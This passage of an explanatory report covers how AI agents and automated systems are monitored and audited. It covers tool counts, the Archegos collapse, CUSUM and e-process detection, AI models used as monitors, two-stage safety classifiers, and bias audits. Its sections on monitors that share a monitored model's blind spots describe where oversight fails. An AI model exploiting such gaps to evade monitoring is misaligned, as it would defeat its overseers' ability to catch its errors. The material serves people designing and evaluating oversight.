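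Stein collected MCP servers from GitHub, where developers share code, and from Smithery, a catalogue of such servers. He removed duplicates and unpopular entries and used a language model to discard anything that wasn't a real server. This cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools by their direct effect into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

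The rise in action tools from 27% to 65% that Srikumar and Nguyen cite comes from this count. Stein measured a share of downloads, though they describe it as a share of the tools agents use. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools developers had published. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it.

Download counts for a payment server don't measure how many payments are made through it. If a café installs the server once and its agent makes 10,000 payments, that counts as one download. A developer who installs the same server on 50 test machines and makes no payments adds 50 more. If the café instead connects to a server that a payment company hosts online, it may not add any downloads.

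Some tools are also too flexible to classify by use. An agent with a browser tool can read the news or buy shares, and a download count doesn't show which. General-purpose tools like this grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the study's 16 months. Stein warns that the method will stop working if agents start to build their own tools as they need them.

The server count is still useful as an early sign. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a trend that Stein tracked in a trial with UK financial authorities. A supervisor who saw that growth could reasonably ask payment firms how much money agents were moving, which the server count doesn't measure.

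### Archegos: a risk split among banks

Archegos Capital Management was the family office of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, meaning that it managed his family's wealth. People, not AI agents, made its decisions, but its collapse in March 2021 is an unusually well-documented case of many parties each seeing only one part of a dangerous situation.

Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client when a share rises, and the client pays the bank when it falls. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, and the client puts down only a fraction of their value. With a 20% deposit, $100 million buys exposure to $500 million of shares. In 2019, Credit Suisse cut Archegos's standard deposit to 7.5%, which would let the same $100 million buy exposure to more than $1.3 billion of shares.

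Archegos spread similar swaps over many banks. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, counted at least eight, according to FX News Group's *CFTC amends its complaint against Archegos*. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals* puts the number at ten or more. Spreading positions was normal practice, which Credit Suisse had helped to establish. In 2006, the bank backed technology that let hedge funds add or change brokers easily, according to Risk.net's *How Credit Suisse fell victim to its own success*.

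On 22 March 2021 the price of ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, began to fall. Three days later, Archegos told its banks on a joint call that it had $120 billion in gross exposure and only $9 billion to $10 billion in equity. It defaulted on 26 March. Credit Suisse, which lost more than any other bank, had seen only about a sixth of the $120 billion. Its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) shows that it had recorded about $20 billion of exposure earlier in the month.

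*Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), reports that Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion. The study also helps to explain who could see what.

| Party | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank | Its own trades with Archegos, and what Archegos told it about the rest | Matching trades at other banks |
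| US regulators | Shares that the banks held | The swaps behind them, which US rules didn't require anyone to report until November 2021 |
| EU supervisors | Swaps with EU banks, and with UK banks until the end of 2020 | Swaps with banks elsewhere |
| Companies and other investors | Rising share prices | Who was behind the buying |

One position at Credit Suisse exceeded 8% of a company's freely traded shares. Six banks with 8% each would together hold nearly half of those shares. The US Department of Justice alleged that by 24 March Hwang effectively controlled more than 50% of ViacomCBS's freely traded shares without anyone outside Archegos knowing. Business Insider reports that the SEC put his stake in another company, GSX Techedu, at 70%.

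The European data shows that reports from only one side of each trade can reveal a firm's exposure, but can also mislead if some of the reporting firms drop out. Archegos itself reported nothing, but EU banks had to report every derivative trade, including those with Archegos. ESMA found that the value of Archegos's swaps with those banks rose by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. However, most of the earlier reported trades had gone through UK banks, which stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020. The reported total therefore fell in early 2021, just before Archegos's exposure rose sharply.

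ESMA found warning signs dating from two months before Archegos defaulted, so even week-old data could have been early enough. But it published its analysis more than a year after the default. Risk.net's *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* notes that only supervisors could see the reports for a whole firm, which excluded the banks still lending to Archegos.

More coverage might not have saved Credit Suisse from its losses on its client Archegos. The bank's inquiry, by outside lawyers, concluded that staff had all the information they needed. Archegos exceeded a $250 million stress-test limit in July 2020 and stayed above it almost every week until it collapsed. Staff switched to a milder test, which Archegos also failed. In February 2021 a credit analyst worried that other banks held the same positions, but in March the bank still returned $2.4 billion of spare collateral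 to Archegos.

The banks also relied on what Archegos told them, and CFTC's *Release Number 8520-22* alleges that Archegos employees repeatedly misled them. A jury later convicted Hwang and his finance chief, Patrick Halligan, and BTW Media reports sentences of 18 and eight years. A combined record would have made those lies easier to catch, and would have helped most at a bank willing to act on its own limits.

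### Who could run a wider monitor

A platform that combined these partial views would need an operator. The possible operators differ in what they can see, what they can compel others to do, and what they might prefer not to find.

| Operator | What it can see | Power to act | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm using the system | Its own systems in full | Can stop them at once | Reporting a failure costs it money and reputation |
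| An exchange or payment network | All activity on its own platform | Can suspend members under its rules | Earns fees from the activity it might have to stop |
| A model or cloud provider | Many customers' use of its product, but seldom the result | Can restrict customers by contract | Its own product may be the cause |
| A supervisor | What the law lets it collect in its sector and country | Can inspect firms and order changes | May want to hide its own earlier mistakes |
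| An independent body | What others must send or agree to send | Usually has none unless a law grants it | Depends on whoever pays for it |

If a model misreads "case of 12" and makes forty cafés order too much milk, the model's provider is in the best position to spot the error, because all forty requests pass through its systems. The provider might see nothing if the cafés ran a downloadable model on their own computers. It also has an obvious reason to describe the fault as forty separate mistakes by customers.

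A supervisor can combine reports that competitors would never share with one another. But its legal authority covers only one sector, and agents operate across sectors. The café's order alone could concern authorities for food, payments and competition. The Financial Stability Board recommends more data sharing between domestic authorities, and notes that many AI suppliers fall outside financial supervision. Since January 2025, EU financial supervisors have been able to oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical, which partly closes that gap.

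On balance, the most plausible operator of the monitor is a supervisor that collects records of links and leaves detailed traces with the firms. An independent auditor would still have to check the supervisor's records, since a state-run monitor can also fail without anyone noticing.

### The case against central collection

Purchases can reveal illness, religion or politics, and replacing names with numbers in the records offers limited protection. If only one customer in a town buys oat milk, insulin and a Norwegian newspaper each week, a neighbour could probably identify her. When AI agents buy for her, the record may also include her instructions, which are often more revealing than the purchases.

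Firms have reason to object to detailed reporting, because a sequence of orders can expose a trading strategy or a supplier's prices, and supervisors' staff sometimes leave to work for competitors. A central store of this data can also attract hackers. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and the SEC later accused a group of traders of profiting from unpublished results stolen in the breach.

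The most serious objection is that an authority able to see every transaction could punish firms it dislikes, or hand data collected for financial stability to tax or immigration officials. Short retention periods and logs of who looked at what would help, but a later government could relax both.

Some questions don't require a central database. Suppose one client controls 15%, 20% and 18% of a company through three different banks, and the banks want to know the total.

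1. The first bank picks a secret number, 700, adds its 15 and passes on 715.
2. The second bank adds 20 and passes on 735.
3. The third bank adds 18 and returns 753.
4. The first bank subtracts 700 and announces the total, 53%.

No bank has revealed its position, though the first and third could work out the second's by combining their figures. More complex protocols prevent that. A calculation like this could have exposed the concentration at Archegos without creating a new store of client data. It would still depend on the banks reporting honestly, a shared way to identify the client, and rules that allowed the banks to take part.

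A calculation of this sort can detect only patterns that someone has already thought to look for. Investigators often need to go back through raw records for patterns nobody expected, which is the strongest argument for keeping some data centrally. A central record of who dealt with whom, when and through which model would support many such searches. If a search turned up something suspicious, the supervisor could ask the firm for the full trace and give a reason. A list of contacts can still reveal a great deal, but privacy would suffer much less than if the supervisor held every instruction and purchase.

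### What supervisors are asking now

Supervisors are still at an earlier stage. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report of 13 October, describes questions that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have put to large, mid-sized and smaller banks. The regulators want to know what limits banks place on AI agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can trace and audit agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the US agencies declined to comment.

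Supervisors in the euro area are asking banks to map their use of AI, including through suppliers, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them. One source said significant gaps remained at some firms.

These inquiries should improve coverage of systems, and the European maps may reveal some links to suppliers. Nothing in the report suggests that supervisors are yet counting agents' transactions or tracing connections between different banks' agents. US regulators are still gathering information and haven't told banks what to do.

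Supervisors also use AI. The European Central Bank's Athena tool helps staff search and sort supervisory documents. Stein's count also depended on a language model, since sorting 177,436 tools by hand would have taken too long. Such software can find patterns only in data that supervisors already hold. In March 2021, a good program might have flagged Archegos in the EU's swap data within hours, but it would have missed the trades with UK banks, which were not in that data.

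## Detecting a change in a stream of data

Measurements of an automated system vary even when nothing is wrong. For example, cafés buy more milk in hot weather, and borrowers miss more payments after Christmas. A detector has to distinguish faults from this ordinary variation. Detectors that catch faults sooner usually raise more false alarms.

### A threshold and a running sum

Suppose a chain of cafés tracks the average value of its purchasing agents' orders each hour. Normally the readings centre on $100, with a standard deviation (a measure of their usual spread) of $10. The simplest detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than a fixed distance from normal. If that distance is three standard deviations, the alarm goes off below $70 or above $130. If the readings follow a bell curve, this produces a false alarm about once every 370 hours.

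Now suppose a faulty update makes the agents overspend by $10 an order. The readings centre on $110 but still exceed $130 only about once every 44 hours. A long run of readings around $112 is very unusual, but the threshold misses it because it is applied to each reading separately, and a single reading of $112 is normal.

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method from factory quality control in the 1950s, adds up the evidence:

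new sum = max(0, old sum + reading − normal average − allowance)

A common choice is an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of five standard deviations, which here are $5 and $50. Each hour, the monitor therefore adds the reading minus $105 to the sum, and it raises an alarm when the sum passes $50.

| Hour | Reading | Reading minus $105 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $104 | −1 | 0 |
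| 2 | $97 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 (fault begins) | $112 | +7 | 7 |
| 4 | $108 | +3 | 10 |
| 5 | $115 | +10 | 20 |
| 6 | $103 | −2 | 18 |
| 7 | $118 | +13 | 31 |
| 8 | $109 | +4 | 35 |
| 9 | $114 | +9 | 44 |
| 10 | $112 | +7 | 51 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds in the eighth hour of the fault, although no reading gets near $130. A second sum can detect falls in the same way.

Without the reset at zero, 100 normal hours would take the sum down to about −$500. The fault adds only about $5 an hour, so the alarm would then go off around 110 hours after the fault began.

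The allowance is half the size of the shift the chain wants to catch. A reading of $105 is equally likely whether the true average is $100 or $110, so it should not count as evidence for either. Bourazas (2026) states in *Statistical Process Control* that this choice gives the shortest average delay for that shift among all charts with the same average time between false alarms. A smaller allowance makes a chart better at finding small shifts but slower to react to large ones.

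### The price of fewer false alarms

With these settings and sums running in both directions, CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 465 observations and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10. JMP, a statistical software company, reports 465.44 and 10.38 in a worked example. A single sum that tracks only rises would give about half as many false alarms.

The actual gaps between false alarms vary a lot around these averages. SigmaXL, another software maker, gives the example of a chart with an average of 370 observations between false alarms and a median of 255, so half the time the first false alarm arrives within 255 observations.

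One false alarm in 465 hours would hardly bother a café chain. But a payment company that checked 10,000 streams every minute, with one false alarm per 465 checks, would get about 21.5 false alarms a minute, or roughly 31,000 a day.

To get only one false alarm a day across all the streams, each stream would have to average 14.4 million observations between false alarms (10,000 streams × 1,440 minutes). When false alarms are this rare, there is a limit to how quickly any detector can react on average, if it must also cope with the least favourable start to a fault. The limit is approximately

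delay ≈ ln(A) ÷ I

where A is the average number of observations between false alarms, ln is the natural logarithm, and I is the average evidence in each observation after the fault begins. For bell-curve data, I is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. With A at 14.4 million, ln(A) is about 16.5.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Evidence per observation | Approximate delay |
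|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 132 minutes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 minutes |

A CUSUM gets close to this. With its limit raised from 5 to about 15 standard deviations, it catches a one-standard-deviation shift in about 31 minutes. False alarms fall by a factor of 31,000 while the delay only triples, which is a very good trade if there is time to wait. The café had only 20 minutes to cancel its repeated orders, so this limit would work only if the fault caused a larger shift. Otherwise, the café would have to accept more false alarms.

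All this assumes that readings are independent and that their normal behavior is known. Real streams have daily and weekly patterns, and a public holiday could trigger alarms on thousands of the 10,000 charts in the same minute.

Combining streams can shorten the detection delay when they share a fault. If forty cafés all receive the same bad update, averaging their readings shrinks the random variation by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. A shift of one standard deviation at each café becomes a shift of about 6.3 standard deviations in the average, which a detector should catch almost immediately. But if only one café has the fault, the shift in the average is only about 0.16 standard deviations. A monitor therefore needs both the individual streams and a combined stream for each group of cafés that use the same model.

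### Drift in the inputs and drift in their meaning

Drift can affect a system's inputs or the relation between those inputs and the correct outcome. A lender's inputs drift when, for example, more self-employed people apply. The relation drifts when applicants look the same as last year's but more of them default, perhaps because a large local employer has closed.

A lender can see input drift on the day it happens, because it already has the application forms, but the drift may be harmless. A good credit model can handle a rise in self-employed applicants if its training data included enough of them, so an alarm about inputs is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that any decision was wrong.

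Drift in the relation between application data and default appears only in loan outcomes, which take months to observe. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and expects 4% of them to default. In January the true rate for new loans rises to 8%. The first payments fall due in February, and the lender counts a loan as defaulted once a payment is 90 days late, so it can't record any defaults on the January loans until May. If the excess takes nine months to become clear, the lender will have made 9,000 loans at the worse rate, and about 360 more of them will default than it expected.

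The detection delay D includes the wait for ground truth, which checking every minute wouldn't shorten. A detector can shorten only the part of the delay that comes afterwards. The lender could learn something by March from an earlier sign, such as missed first payments. But this sign is less reliable, because some people who miss the first payment just forgot to set up a bank transfer.

Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether the applicants a lender rejected would have repaid. If the lender's model becomes too strict, the good borrowers it rejects will be missing from the repayment data, and the default rate may even fall. The lender could detect this error by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and tracking whether they repay, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

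### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

While a firm waits for outcomes, it can estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that decisions made with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time.

For example, suppose a model makes 600 decisions at 95% confidence and 400 at 70%. Its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. The next month's cases are harder, so it makes 400 decisions at 95% and 600 at 70%, and its expected accuracy falls to 80%. The firm learns of this probable decline without waiting for any outcomes.

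The method fails when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Suppose the mix of cases is the same as in the first month, but decisions made at 95% confidence are now right only 80% of the time. True accuracy has fallen to 76%, but the estimate is still 85% because the model receives the same kind of inputs and outputs the same confidence.

Any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will produce the same estimate for two situations in which those are identical, even if the correct answers differ. The firm therefore has to find out some of the correct answers, for instance by having staff rework a small random sample each week.

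### Testing that allows constant checking

Reworked cases arrive a few at a time, and running an ordinary statistical test after each batch increases the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once. In the standard textbook case, repeating it ten times as the data grow raises that chance to about 19%, and repeating it 100 times raises it to about 37%. The chance approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

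E-processes are measures of evidence that remain valid however often someone checks them. They are easiest to understand as a bet against the claim that all is well. Suppose an agency claims that its benefits software makes errors in no more than 2% of cases. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets all her money on each case that staff rework. Every error multiplies her money by 3, and every correct decision multiplies it by about 0.96.

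If the true error rate is 2%, the bet is fair (0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 1), and at lower error rates she loses money on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The agency can therefore check her balance after every case and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

Five errors in the first 50 cases would bring her to about $37, while four would leave her with about $12. If the true error rate is 6%, she will typically need around 110 cases to reach $20.

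This protection slows detection when the fault starts late. After 500 cases with a 2% error rate, the sceptic would typically have less than a hundredth of a cent left. If errors then rose to 6%, she would need about 460 more cases instead of 110. CUSUM avoids this delay because its reset at zero amounts to restoring her balance to one dollar whenever it falls below that. It finds late faults sooner, but because her money is always replenished, a false alarm is sure to come eventually. An agency deciding whether to accept new software may prefer the e-process, while CUSUM makes more sense for software that will run for years.

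### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Many of the failures that matter most are single bad transactions, with no lasting shift to detect. Suppose a payment network screens a million transactions, and one in 10,000 is harmful. Its detector flags 99% of the harmful transactions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

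The network gets 10,098 alarms, and only 99 of them (about 1%) are correct. Reviewers would need about 840 hours to check them all at five minutes each.

A more sensitive detector would hardly change this, because it could find only one more harmful transaction. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and make half of all alarms correct. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

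An alarm is useful even when it is probably false. A flagged transaction here is about 98 times as likely to be harmful as the average one, which justifies examining it more closely but not blocking it.

### AI models as detectors

CUSUM works only on numbers, but an agent's trace is largely text and tool calls, and a mistake in it may not change any number the operator measures.

A simple check can fail badly at detecting a change. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that reads an agent's records without using a language model. The test corrupted 374 tool calls but kept them in a valid format. One layer of the monitor fired on 3.2% of the corrupted traces and on 3.5% of the same tasks without corruption. A corrupted call runs normally, as an order for twelve cases of milk instead of one would, so it produces no error message for the monitor to detect.

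The same work shows why a monitor that withholds answers should be compared with withholding the same number at random. When the monitor withheld about a third of one model's answers, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding a third at random would have lowered it to 37.1%.

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains an AI model to read a trace for its meaning while the agents are still working. After each step, the model receives the trace so far and either lets the agents continue or raises an alarm that identifies the step that went wrong and the agent responsible. The model is meant to detect the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

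The data are 2,272 traces from teams of AI agents working on coding, mathematics and research questions. The agents succeeded without a serious error in 1,158 traces and failed in 1,114. The researchers created more than half of the failures by inserting a fault into a successful run, so they knew where the error was. For the naturally occurring failures, they used several calls to a language model to propose and check the decisive step.

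Zhang and colleagues first trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on pairs of traces that were identical except for the decisive error, then rewarded it for naming the right step and agent. They tested the resulting model, AgentForesight-7B, on 332 traces kept out of training, and gave the same task to nine other models that had no special training for it. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which a model raised any alarm. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which it named exactly the right step.

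| Model | False-alarm rate | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 68.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 38.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 90.5% | 20.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.6% | 10.4% |

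Seven of the nine untrained models interrupted more than half of the runs that were going well, partly because they checked each run repeatedly. The traces average 11.5 steps, and a model with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt about 45% of successful runs of that length.

AgentForesight-7B did much better. It interrupted four of the 169 successful runs in the test, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The test also resembled its training data, which gave it an advantage over the others. Half of the test runs were failures, but if only 1% of tasks failed in real use, 10,000 tasks would produce about 235 false alarms and, on the paper's counts, fewer than 80 correct ones. About a quarter of its alarms would be correct, which many operators could accept. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would interrupt about 4,300 successful tasks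 out of the same 10,000.

A second test used failed runs from an outside collection called Who&When. AgentForesight-7B scored 57.7% for step accuracy and GPT-4.1 scored 38.1%. Those percentages fit 15 correct out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests that each model was scored only on runs in which it raised an alarm. If so, the two models found about the same number of errors, and AgentForesight-7B scored higher because it raised fewer wrong alarms.

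AgentForesight-7B has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about one second per check compared with 26 seconds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the agents had to wait for each verdict, the slower model would add about five minutes to an average run. AgentForesight-7B was not tested on purchasing or payments, so its error rates there could be quite different.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand, a case closer to the café. They work for the company that built the agent. In one batch of computer-generated test conversations, reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated quality gate had caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, the gate caught none of the 23 confirmed defects.

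The gate tended to miss errors that spanned several turns. In one conversation, a customer asked what was in the cart, said they had just realized they were allergic to dairy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Each message is unremarkable on its own, and the danger is apparent only when someone compares the allergy with the contents of the cart.

The AI judge behind the gate had often recorded such problems, writing 114 notes about faulty carts or confirmations across 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), and it filed 113 of those notes under brand voice. The gate used none of the three scores, because its designers had set it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. The numbers are small and come from one product, but they show that a detector's benchmark score can be a poor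 guide to what it will report to an operator.

### Two-stage screening

Anthropic runs a check that needs little compute before one that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 method for recognizing objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little compute quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

Anthropic screens conversations for requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The extra computation this requires fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

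The first stage is a linear probe. As the protected model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to get a score. This requires almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. If the score passes a threshold, a separate AI model reads the exchange and gives its own score, and the system bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two.

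The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of traffic that goes on to the second. An earlier two-stage version used a small language model as its first check, at about a third of the cost of the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, that comes to 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the supposedly cheap first stage accounts for 77% of it. The probe brings c₁ close to zero and escalates 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of the earlier cost, in line with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Screening in stages doesn't explain the whole fall from 23.7%, since they also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient.

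Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one uses little computing and customers don't notice it. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the full system flagged only 0.05% of exchanges for refusal, and the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for its original system. However, the paper's table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, which would make the reduction about a third.

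Missed cases are harder to correct than false alarms, because the second stage receives only what the first stage flags. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful cases that reach it, the two together catch about 90%. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold for flagging, even if that sends more cases to the second.

Two stages could also help the payment network with its 10,098 alarms. Suppose a second detector, with the same 99% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate, checks all of them. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about 98 harmful and 100 harmless transactions remain flagged, so about half the remaining alarms are correct. But if the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 harmless transactions remain flagged and only about 2% of the remaining alarms are correct.

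### Monitors that repeat the system's mistakes

Independence is a doubtful assumption when both detectors are AI models, and just as doubtful when one model monitors another. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its orders wrong and a monitor misses 5% of those errors. Then one order in 2,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent and misses half of its errors, the figure rises to one in 200.

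Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

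The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the rate at which a monitor misses errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring monitoring. Nine models judged other models' answers without access to the correct ones, and they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

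In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. A firm that relied on this judge would have picked the less accurate model and greatly overestimated both.

Voting among several models doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting doesn't identify which one.

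In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different type of model would make different mistakes. They compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, at grading answers against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Some of this agreement may come from grading more strictly than the human raters did, which isn't quite the same as a shared blind spot.

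They also calculated what would happen if Jev passed its least certain cases to a language model. The language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev, so using them only for these cases would save a lot of money. But the combination would be at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

Results for Anthropic's probe are more encouraging. Its scores on attempted attacks were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The probe and the classifier learned from similar examples, but the probe uses the protected model's internal activations, while the classifier uses text. This suggests that using different evidence matters more for a monitor than coming from a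 different company.

Simple evidence can be enough. If a café's agent misreads "case of 12" on a wholesaler's page as a single carton, a monitor running on the same model may well make the same mistake and approve the order. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the cartons ordered with the number used last week would flag the order before it went out.

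## Auditing a deployed system

A firm usually chooses its own detectors and decides how large a change should trigger an alarm. A lender could set every limit so high that no alarm ever sounded, and then cite the lack of alarms as evidence that its system was working well. An audit brings in someone else to check. How far the result can be trusted depends on what the auditor could see and who paid for the audit.

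### Six methods

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's software treats men and women alike. Six common methods could each contribute something.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test applications | Sends in two applications that differ only in sex | That sex changes the answer | How many real customers this affects |
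| Simulated users | Runs automated accounts that browse and apply for weeks | How the system reacts to a person's history | Whether real people behave like the accounts |
| Scraping | Collects published offers and prices in bulk | What the lender shows the public | Refusals, and anything behind a login |
| Analysis of decision logs | Compares past decisions about real customers | Approval rates for each group | Why the rates differ |
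| Access to model and code | Runs the software on chosen inputs and examines its workings | Which inputs change the score, and how | What staff do with the score |
| Examination of procedures | Reads policies and interviews staff | Whether anyone is responsible for catching errors | Whether the decisions are right |

Suppose the auditor sends 400 pairs of applications. In 340 pairs, both applicants get the same answer. The lender approves only the man in 40 pairs and only the woman in 20. If sex made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur about once in 70 audits. This calculation applies when the lender's answers also vary for other reasons, such as different staff making the final decision. If the software always gives the same answer to the same application, one pair with different answers proves that sex mattered in that case.

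Logs cover real customers but don't separate causes as clearly as paired tests do. If the lender refuses 30% of women and 20% of men, the reason could be sex itself, a penalty for part-time work or a difference in income. An auditor who finds such a gap in the logs can use paired tests to find the cause.

An auditor with access to the model can run thousands of paired tests in minutes. But Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a model is only one part of a longer pipeline. An auditor who tests only a lender's model might never notice that the lender's web form turns every blank income field into a zero. Testing one lender's model also wouldn't show whether several lenders' software had settled on the same high interest rate, because collusion requires its own tests.

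### Who employs the auditor

An internal auditor works for the firm that runs the system. A commissioned auditor is an outsider whom the firm hires. An independent auditor, such as a regulator, a national audit office or a university researcher, does not need payment or an invitation from the firm.

More independent auditors tend to have less access to the system. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, so they can see everything inside the model. Commissioned auditors typically get grey-box access, which covers documents and some internal information. Outside researchers have black-box access, so they can only send inputs and look at outputs. Regulators are the exception, because the law can give them both independence and access.

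An auditor paid by the firm it audits has a reason to keep that firm happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes remedies including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop firms from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for finding ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the audited firm. The paper covers developers of the most capable AI models, but a lender's auditor would face the same temptations.

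### The impact ratio

Many bias audits rely on one number, the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a system selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a hiring tool advances 40% of women and 60% of men to interviews, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. US regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look.

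The ratio does not account for sample size. If the tool selected four of ten women and six of ten men, the ratio would also be 0.67, but a gap of at least two people would arise about half the time even if everyone had an equal chance of selection. With the same selection rates and 1,000 people in each group, chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

An audit's result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool passes 90% of women and 96% of men, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, which is close to parity, but the tool rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

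A more basic problem is that two reasonable tests of fairness can give opposite results. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The tool's developer replied that the scores were equally reliable for different groups.

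A tool's flags can be equally reliable in two groups even if it wrongly flags a larger share of one group. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. The tool flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 70% of those flagged in each group reoffend. It has then wrongly flagged 150 of the 500 people in the first group who did not reoffend (30%), but only 60 of the 800 in the second (7.5%). More data would not settle whether the tool is fair, so whoever orders an audit needs to choose the test of fairness beforehand.

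### How many decisions an audit needs

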